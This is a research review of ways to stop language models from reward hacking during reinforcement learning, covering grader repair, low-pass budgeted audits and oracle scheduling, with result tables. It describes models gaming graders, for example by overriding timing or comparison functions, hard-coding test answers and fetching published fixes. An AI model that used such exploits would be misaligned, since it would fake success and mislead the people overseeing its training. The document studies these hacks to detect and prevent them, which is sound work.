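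Screening hacks creates a similar incentive, because a screened hack does not receive the negative advantage that an honest failure does. This led to little hacking in the Tencent run. Its flags covered tampering whether or not the answer was correct. That should suit screening better than correctness labels, with which Wong and colleagues saw hacking emerge in four of ten runs. But with only one Tencent run, the same kind of failure could easily have been missed.

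### How repair works during training

The repair procedure has four steps:

1. The training program pays every rollout as usual, including flagged ones.
2. When a passing rollout triggers the detector, Qwen3-32B receives the code and the evidence and proposes a change to the grader. It may lock the tests, move the expected answers out of reach or run the tests in a separate process.
3. A program puts the change through three checks, called validation gates. The problem statement and the existing tests must remain intact, the flagged rollout must now fail, and the reference solution and earlier unflagged solutions must still pass. The repair model gets up to three attempts.
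4. The repaired grader takes over from the next step, and the program tries the same change on repositories with a similar structure.

Rewarding a hack once does little harm if a repair to the grader soon stops it from working. After the repair, the hack gets a reward of 0, and its advantage is negative in any group that also contains a correct solution. The model also gains nothing at that step by hiding its intentions in its reasoning. Over a longer period, though, hacks that the detector misses keep their full reward, so training can still favour them.

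The validation gates make false flags nearly harmless. If a flagged rollout is a correct solution, a repair could pass the gates only by rejecting that solution while accepting other correct ones. In the two main repair runs, 448 false flags led to repair attempts, and the gates rejected all of those attempts.

Lu and colleagues prove that this must happen if every acceptable repair treats all correct solutions alike. That assumption can fail if, for example, the repair is a tighter time limit, which would reject a slow correct solution and accept a fast one.

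Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. One of their repairs passed a replay of all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new correct one, because the repaired grader no longer received a file that the new solution needed. They caught the error by having a model solve the task from scratch, a check that the Tencent procedure lacks.

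The gates also have to run the tests rather than rely on a model's prediction of the results. Rajan has since rechecked the repairs described earlier, in which a language-model judge decided whether a new test would block a wrong patch. Of the eight repaired tasks that were really hackable, the judge counted five as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only two. Part of the shortfall arose because the procedure was mistakenly given the wrong set of patches to block.

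### What repair costs

In the best Tencent run, the repair model wrote 11 patches, and the program copied them 341 times into other repositories. This secured all 256 graders and used 0.49 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). A full training run took between 108 and 196 GPU-hours, so the repairs added less than 0.5% to the compute. The detector still had to examine passing rollouts throughout the run, and the repair model shared four of the run's eight processors with training.

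Copying patches took little compute partly because each flaw appeared in 32 repositories. Without copying, the repair model wrote 82 patches in 0.86 GPU-hours and fixed only 81 repositories. Hacking still stayed at 0.30%, which suggests that a developer can prevent a hacking habit from forming without closing every loophole.

Repair by people takes much longer. Rajan cites a team that spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 could still be hacked.

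### Repair before training or during it

If developers repaired graders before training, they would not need to run a repair system during it. Lu and colleagues tested this by repairing only the flaws that the model was already exploiting before reinforcement learning began.

| Repair | Repositories fixed | Hacks over the whole run | New tasks solved (Pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no copying | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
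| Before training, with copying | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, no copying | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, with copying | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Early repair was almost useless without copying, because the untrained model exploited so few of the flaws. When repairs were copied, early repair suppressed hacking as well as repair during training did. It still missed two entire families, those with readable test cases and those with comparisons that the code could override. These families accounted for 14 of the 19 hacks in the run. Timing therefore mattered less for hacking than the number of graders repaired. Repair during training may have helped the model learn more, but the difference is only six tasks out of 120.

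A dedicated attacker can find more flaws in advance than the untrained model does. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) defines hardening as patching a grader to eliminate exploits. Its example is a grader that times programs with an ordinary Python function. A submitted program can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so the program appears infinitely fast. Moving the timer into a separate process would prevent this.

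Zeng and colleagues automated the search for such flaws. One model can see the grader's source code and attacks the grader, another repairs it, and the attacker tries again. They tested the results on 102 command-line tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

| State of the grader | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with the source code in view | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
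| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repaired once, after up to 15 successful attacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Attacked and repaired in up to 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

A single repair is less effective because the new grader has weaknesses of its own. In one task, the grader used a library function to compare results, and the attacker replaced it with one that did nothing. The repair model wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the attacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early. Repeated repair blocked these attacks one at a time, but even after the last round, an attacker who could read the source code usually succeeded.

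The result also depends on which model attempts the hacks. In Rajan's sample of 49 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 11, after Rajan excluded three where the supposed hack was actually the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28 or 29 in each of three runs on the same tests. Similarly, a model that improves during reinforcement learning may become able to hack tasks that passed an earlier audit.

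According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's engineers had an agent attack their environments and kept repairing them until it could no longer find an exploit. They still found hacks during training, though always in fewer than 2% of rollouts, and used them to guide further repairs. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a rule, added late in training, that blocked any command combining a link to the project's repository with a download tool. The engineers found by manual inspection that the rule effectively ended the hacking. Xiaomi used network isolation to keep its agents from reaching published fixes, but the Qwen engineers considered a complete network block unreasonable because agents need to install packages and read documentation.

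Repair can be delayed, but it works much less well once the model has a habit of hacking. When Lu and colleagues delayed each repair by 20 or 50 steps, hacks made up only 0.21% and 0.38% of rollouts, respectively, because hacking would not have taken off until step 72. In a model that already hacked in 88.3% of its rollouts, repair reduced successful hacks to zero within two steps. But repair had removed the reward for hacking without removing the habit, and after 80 steps of training with repair, the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with flawed graders.

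### Wrong answers that tamper with nothing

Locking files and isolating the grader cannot fix a specification gap. Lu and colleagues studied such gaps in 32 further repositories, where the grader was fully protected but tested only two or three cases. One task asked for the largest common divisor that a pair of operations on a number could produce. The tests covered 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15.

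To find such answers, a program generates five new inputs from the problem statement and runs the passing solutions from the same group on them. If the solutions disagree, at least one is wrong. The repair model then writes new test inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. If the solutions all agree, the program still checks their answer against the problem statement, since they can all share a mistake.

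The next table gives the results of 60 steps of training.

| What triggers a repair | Repairs | Hacks over the whole run | New tasks solved (Pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| The ordinary detector | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| The ordinary detector or disagreeing answers | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

Comparing answers cut hacking by a factor of more than ten, but the model solved no more new tasks than it did with the ordinary detector alone. The method does not need to distinguish a deliberate shortcut from an accidental bug, because a test that catches either one improves the grader. The comparison finds suspicious answers without an oracle, but repairing the grader still requires one to supply trustworthy expected outputs. Here the reference solution served as the oracle.

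In a separate test, the repair model fixed 30 of the 32 graders by adding test cases. The run with the ordinary detector was therefore limited by the detector, not by the model's ability to write tests. The wrong answers involved no tampering, so the detector almost never triggered a repair. A developer with reference solutions could add such tests to every task before training instead of waiting for a disagreement.

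### How far the results carry

Each result in the Tencent study comes from a single training run. Lu and colleagues report that repair with copying beat screening on new tasks with a p-value of 0.043, but they calculated it by resampling the 120 tasks, so it does not reflect how much the result would change if they repeated the training. That variation can be large. In *SimHack*, predictions of when hacking would typically take over in further runs were off by 24% on average, even when they were based on five runs of the same recipe.

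The advantage of repair also shrank on another set of 64 tasks, which had kinds of loopholes that the model had not seen in training. The model succeeded in 54.1% of its attempts after repair with copying, 53.1% after screening and 51.4% after penalties, with no hacks in any case. In another run, auditing 30% of rollouts with a correctness oracle worked about as well as screening on both sets.

All the runs used one model with four billion parameters on Python tasks that required a single answer. An agent that works for hours with databases and outside services can interfere with its grader in ways that these checks don't monitor. The starting model had also learned from 3,000 hacks, so the researchers knew many of its methods in advance. A model that discovers its own methods might find more that the detector misses.

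### When repair makes a detector unnecessary

A developer doesn't need a detector if the grader accepts only intended solutions. Such a grader is possible for Countdown-Code, because a program can run the original test on the model's expression and reject any expression that uses powers.

Most software tasks have no complete test. Xiaomi's engineers found hacks after their attacker had stopped searching, so a clean audit is not enough to justify switching detection off. Repairing the grader during training does not replace the detector either, because engineers need the detector's flags to find the next flaw.

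Repairing the grader requires less from a detector than penalizing rollouts does. A penalty requires a verdict before each update, but a repair can wait 20 steps or more, so a slower check on a sample of rollouts might be enough. False flags also matter less when the developer has correct solutions to test repairs against and can reject the bad ones. Missed hacks are as harmful as before, because exploiting an unnoticed flaw still earns the full reward.

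## Checking only some rollouts with the oracle

An audit sends a rollout to the correctness oracle during training. Audits can expose hard-coded answers and other hacks that don't change any protected files. A developer who lacks the resources to check every rollout can still check some.

Only rollouts that passed the quick check need an audit. Li and colleagues audited every passing rollout for 40 steps in the programming environment of Wong, Engels and Nanda. This took 5,161 audits for 10,240 rollouts, about half as many as auditing every rollout. However, audits restricted to passing rollouts never find correct work that the quick check rejected.

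The developer then has to choose which passing rollouts to audit and what reward a caught hack should get. Li and colleagues prove that if GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, the average update depends on each hack's chance of being audited multiplied by the reward it loses when caught. Auditing a hack a third of the time and taking away 6 points therefore has the same average effect as auditing it every time and taking away 2, though individual updates vary more with the less frequent audits. The average effects are no longer the same if GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

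### Why a hack with few passing siblings gains most

Suppose a group of $K$ rollouts contains $k$ passes and the rest are ordinary failures. An uncaught hack then has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

When fewer rollouts pass, each pass lies further above the group's mean. The table gives the values for a group of 16. Its last column assumes that all the passes are hacks and that each caught hack receives the reflected reward described earlier, so auditing the whole group reverses every advantage.

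| Passes in the group | Advantage of an uncaught hack | Change in advantage per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −7.50 |
| 2 | +2.56 | −5.12 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −3.35 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −1.94 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.12 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve audits could produce a total change of 90 if they reverse twelve lone hacks, but only about 13 if they reverse one group of twelve hacks. In practice, some passes are correct, and auditing them changes nothing.

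### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

Li and colleagues turn this into a selection rule, which they call low-pass budgeted audits:

1. Run the cheap check on the whole batch and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a fixed fraction of all the passes in the batch.
3. Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, audit every pass in a group before moving to the next.
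4. When a group is too large for the remaining budget, audit all of it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes, then stop.
5. Give every caught hack the reflected reward.

For example, suppose four groups have 1, 3, 6 and 11 passes, and the budget is a third of the 21 passes, or 7 audits. The first two groups use 4 audits. The third needs 6 but only 3 remain, so the program audits it with probability one half and does not audit the fourth.

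A theorem gives conditions under which this order minimises the hack mass, the total advantage that remains on hacks after the audits. It covers rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give all caught hacks the same reward. If the reduction in hack mass per audit is never negative and never rises with the number of passes, none of these rules does better on average than this order. The proof resembles packing a bag of limited weight by taking the items with the highest value per kilogram first. A rule that also used the content of the answers could do better.

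Real groups mix hacks with correct answers, so the condition might fail. The researchers checked it on stored batches from both their environments. The low-pass order was optimal in 123 of 144 cases and very close to optimal in the other 21.

### Results on programming problems

The LeetCode experiments used the same rewards and starting model as the earlier comparison of penalties. The starting model hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts. A caught hack earned either 0.5, the same as a failure, or the reflected reward of −2.5. Rows with several hacking rates show three repetitions, and the others show one run.

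| Passing rollouts audited | A caught hack earns | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 |
| A third, chosen singly at random | −2.5 | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% | about 2,650 |
| A third, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% | 2,451–2,714 |
| A third, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.08%, 0.00%, 0.16% | 1,314–1,385 |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
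| The 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| The 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

Low-pass audits ended hacking within about ten steps, while random audits with the same budget rule and penalty had little effect. Low-pass auditing also used about half as many audits, because the budget is a fraction of the passes and there are fewer passes once the hacks disappear.

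The inequality for imperfect detectors gives a rough explanation. An audit rate of 33% acts like a detector that catches 33% of hacks, and the reflected reward corresponds to $p = 2$. Under random audits, hacking therefore has a higher expected reward than honest work on problems where honest attempts succeed less than about 34% of the time. The low-pass order raises the audit rate on hard problems, where few rollouts pass, and lowers it on easy ones, where a hack gains little over honest work.

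Low-pass audits also caught hacks more often in the first five steps, when 55 to 63% of them found one, compared with 44 to 46% of audits of random groups.

Choosing the right groups to audit did not help when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. Such audits only stop reinforcing hacks in the audited groups, while hacks in the other groups keep their full advantage. As hacking spread, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

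With low-pass audits, the model also almost stopped trying to replace the test function. At the end of training, it tried to in at most 0.4% of its answers, compared with 84 to 95% after audits of random groups. On new problems, it hacked in 0.1 to 0.3% of its answers, compared with 49 to 62%. However, the share of correct answers hardly differed, so low-pass audits did not make the model better at programming.

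### When the budget is too small

Checking 20% of passes with the oracle was enough to keep hacking low in both runs that tried it, at 0.12% and 0.27% by the end. At 10%, low-pass audits failed, leaving hacking at 40.2% and 45.0%, because they corrected too few groups to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks in the others.

A heavier penalty helped only temporarily. When a caught hack earned a reward of −11.5, the hacking rate fell to about 2%, but it rose back to 10.2% by the end of the run and reached 44.9% within ten more steps. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains much of this, because it makes −11.5 equivalent to −2.5 in a group that contains only hacks and failures.

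Scaling the correction after that division worked better. The researchers computed how much the audits had changed each advantage and multiplied that change by 3.1. Hacking fell to 0.04% with about 450 audits, fewer than one per 20 rollouts. This was a single run, but it suggests that the failure at 10% came from too weak a correction as well as too few audits.

The best budget may also depend on when auditing starts. In a pilot that began 40 steps later in the unprotected run, low-pass audits of 20% of passes left hacking at 31.3%, probably because the model's tendency to hack was stronger by then.

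Li and colleagues tried to predict from the starting model whether a design would work. They computed the design's hack mass on about 1,000 tasks and predicted success if the result was negative. This was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction in advance. However, the size of the hack mass did not reliably predict how much hacking would remain. In the pilot, one rule made the hack mass more negative than the low-pass order did, but left more hacking (47.8%). The prediction also requires additional oracle verdicts. One set of 1,000 groups in Countdown-Code contained 5,250 passes to check, more than a full audit of all 40 training steps would require.

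### A full audit with 28% of the checks

In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared partial audits with a full one. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that initially hacked in 25.4% of its rollouts. A pass earned a reward of 1.2, a failure 0.2 and a caught hack −0.8. The audit budget was 28% of passes. All results in the table come from the first repetition.

| Passing rollouts audited | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new puzzles, relative to low-pass audits | Audits |
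|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12% | +2.1 points | 5,089 |
| Fewest passes first | 0.08% | – | 1,403 |
| Whole groups in random order | 50.12% | −5.3 points | 2,368 |
| Single passes at random, larger penalty | 0.82% | −6.1 points | 1,341 |
| Random groups, scaled-up correction | 2.19% | −8.0 points | 1,429 |
| Scaled-up correction, favouring groups with few passes | 0.27% | −1.2 points | 1,498 |

Low-pass audits suppressed hacking as well as the full audit did, with 28% of the checks. In the other two repetitions, accuracy on new puzzles with low-pass audits was the same as with the full audit in one and 2.2 points higher in the other, so making fewer checks had no consistent disadvantage.

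The number of audits could fall further in principle. The researchers also tested a rule that was given every verdict in advance and audited the groups where the verdicts would change the advantages most. It matched the low-pass order with 648 audits. Developers could not use this rule, because it requires the verdicts before any audits are done, but it shows that more than half of the low-pass audits were unnecessary.

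### Why unbiased random audits lost accuracy

The two designs with random selection and a larger correction are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions they average out to a full audit. The first audits each pass with probability 0.28 and makes the penalty large enough to compensate for the hacks it misses. A caught hack earns

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94$$

Since an uncaught hack still gets a reward of 1.2, the average reward for a hack is −0.8, the same as in a full audit. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed the second design in October 2026. It audits whole groups at random and divides the resulting change in each advantage by the audit probability.

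Both designs suppressed hacking, but in all three repetitions the models solved fewer new puzzles than with low-pass audits. The gap was 6.1 to 11.8 points for the first design and 8.0 to 11.5 for the second. Some answers ran into the length limit, but almost none became correct when the model was allowed to finish them.

For example, in a group of four hacks and four failures, a full audit changes each hack's advantage from +0.94 to −0.94. With the second design, the advantage is about −5.75 when the program audits the group and +0.94 when it does not. The average is right, but the correction is about six times too large when the program audits the group, and the model learns to hack when it does not.

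The average itself didn't cause the loss, since the full audit has the same average and lost no accuracy. Giving groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit raised accuracy by 6.8 points, recovering most of the loss. The researchers chose these chances using the 5,250 verdicts mentioned above, which the table doesn't count, and ran the test once. They haven't identified which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

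The first design works only if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the division, a single reward of −5.94 inflates that standard deviation. If the oracle catches one of four hacks, that hack's advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks still get +0.59 each. In a run with this division, hacking stayed at 19.1%.

Unbiased corrections may still suit very small budgets. On the LeetCode problems, the group-level version reduced hacking to 0.8% with 10% of passes audited, where ordinary low-pass audits had failed.

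### Buying answers for some of the problems

Random selection also failed in a related setting, where the developer buys correct answers to maths problems instead of verdicts on rollouts. Without an answer key, a program can reward each rollout for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. This works until the model becomes confident in wrong answers, which training then reinforces.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used the true answer for 20% of problems and the majority answer for the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

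| True answers used for | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by a trained predictor | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All problems | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The predictor estimates which majority answers are wrong and how much the true answer would change the advantages. It uses the model's activations, the lengths of its answers and how much they agree. Querying the oracle at random was no better than not querying it at all.

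The two middle rows differ in more than selection, because the method with the predictor also drops problems with doubtful majority answers that it does not correct. Dropping them matters, since random selection improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with true answers. A developer with few oracle verdicts may therefore do better to leave some unverified rollouts out of the update. Li and colleagues tried this in Countdown-Code by training only on audited groups. Hacking fell to 0.04%, but a third of the answers to new puzzles were cut off at the length limit.

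### The projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards alone and use audits of accepted responses to change the direction of the update.

Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the proxy reward fastest, and $h$ the direction that makes hacks more likely fastest. The obvious correction is to move against $h$, but this may also make correct answers less likely. The projected correction first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

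$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g, \qquad \text{update} = g - \lambda h_\perp$$

The strength of the correction is $\lambda$. Because $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, the correction doesn't change how fast the proxy reward rises. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks must come with an equal gain in correct answers.

Hacks become less likely only if the correction is stronger than the pressure toward them:

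$$\lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 > h \cdot g$$

For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.5, 1)$, then $h_\perp = (0, 1)$. The probability of a hack changes at a rate of $0.5 - \lambda$, so it falls for any $\lambda$ above 0.5. If $h$ were $(0.5, 0)$, it would point the same way as $g$, so $h_\perp$ would be zero and no value of $\lambda$ would help.

The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the model might produce and that both directions are known exactly. Moya and colleagues tested the method under less ideal conditions on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of answers correct. With their method, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter were audited. Random audits can therefore work well, at least for a small model with one simple hack that a hint in every prompt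 makes easy to copy.

The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimiser and gave up the guarantee. Hacking still rose to 64.8%, compared with only 15.2% without the projection. The projection may have contributed because it protects the rate at which answers pass, and on a puzzle that the model cannot solve, the model can only hack less by passing less often.

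### Using the oracle on some steps only

A simpler schedule uses the cheap grader on most training steps and the oracle on every rollout in the remaining steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this schedule on their decimal sums, using graders with a known flaw, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word.

The effect of the flaw depended on the word. When it was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did the arithmetic, but when it was "python", the model wrote computer code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader.

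Using the oracle on every tenth step mostly fixed the milder failure, in which progress stalls. When the flaw destroyed the skill, this schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the oracle on every second step. With 256 rollouts per step and 500 steps, using the oracle on every second step takes 64,000 checks, compared with 12,800 on every tenth.

Even when training succeeded, the model usually kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty grader, but it learned to combine the pattern with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, so all advantages on its steps were zero. The model therefore learned only from the oracle's steps, which preserved its ability to reason correctly but did not remove the pattern.

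The schedule has two weaknesses that low-pass audits avoid. Between oracle steps, every hack earns its full reward, and on oracle steps a hack earns the same as any other wrong answer. Giving hacks a lower reward than other wrong answers might have made the sparse schedule more effective, but Egashira and colleagues did not test this.

### What random checks are good for

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies random audits in a cascade, where a cheap model answers each query and a verifier decides whether to pass it to an expensive model. The developer retrains the cheap model on the answers the verifier rejected. In a simulation, 25% of the answers delivered to users were still wrong after eight rounds. Auditing a random 40% of items and adding the mistakes to the training data reduced this only to 22%.

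Rajput and colleagues explain that most audits fell on inputs where the verifier was already reliable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated verifier approved everything in a region that covered 70% of the inputs. The cheap model also limited the results. Even after training on correct labels for every item, it got 24.8% wrong, and the verifier would have approved most of those mistakes. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against random audits in reinforcement learning, where a caught hack also loses its reward.

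Random checks are more useful for measurement. When Rajput and colleagues ran a real cascade on school maths problems, the error rate estimated from the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32%. Low-pass audits would overestimate the rate because they sample where hacks are most common. A developer who wants to know the hacking rate therefore needs a separate random sample of passes. If 10% of passes are hacks, 200 random checks will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points.

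Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, build such checks into a system that verifies answers as they arrive. The system accepts answers with high scores from a cheap verifier, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to the oracle. It also sends the oracle a few of the high-scoring answers, because otherwise it could not detect that its acceptance threshold was too low.

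### If the oracle is slow or makes mistakes

The oracle was reliable and took little compute in both environments, so Li and colleagues measured savings only in the number of checks. Nobody has shown that low-pass audits work where limiting the number of checks is a necessity. If each check took 50 seconds, as Xu and colleagues measured for software tests, the Countdown-Code audits would take about 20 hours on one server instead of 71.

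With enough machines to run all the checks at once, checking fewer rollouts would not reduce the waiting time. The ten-minute oracle from the earlier example would delay each step by ten minutes whether it checked 30 rollouts or 130. Using the oracle on every second step would halve the total delay.

Wrong verdicts could do more damage under low-pass audits, which check the groups with the fewest passes first, than under random ones. If the only pass in a group of 16 is an honest solution, its advantage is +3.75. If the oracle wrongly rejects it, perhaps because a slow test timed out, the advantage becomes −3.75. The oracle's mistakes would therefore fall on the hard problems, where the model has the fewest successes to learn from.

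The experiments also lasted only 40 steps and began after hacking had appeared. Longer runs would show whether hacking returns in the groups with many passes, which the rule does not audit.
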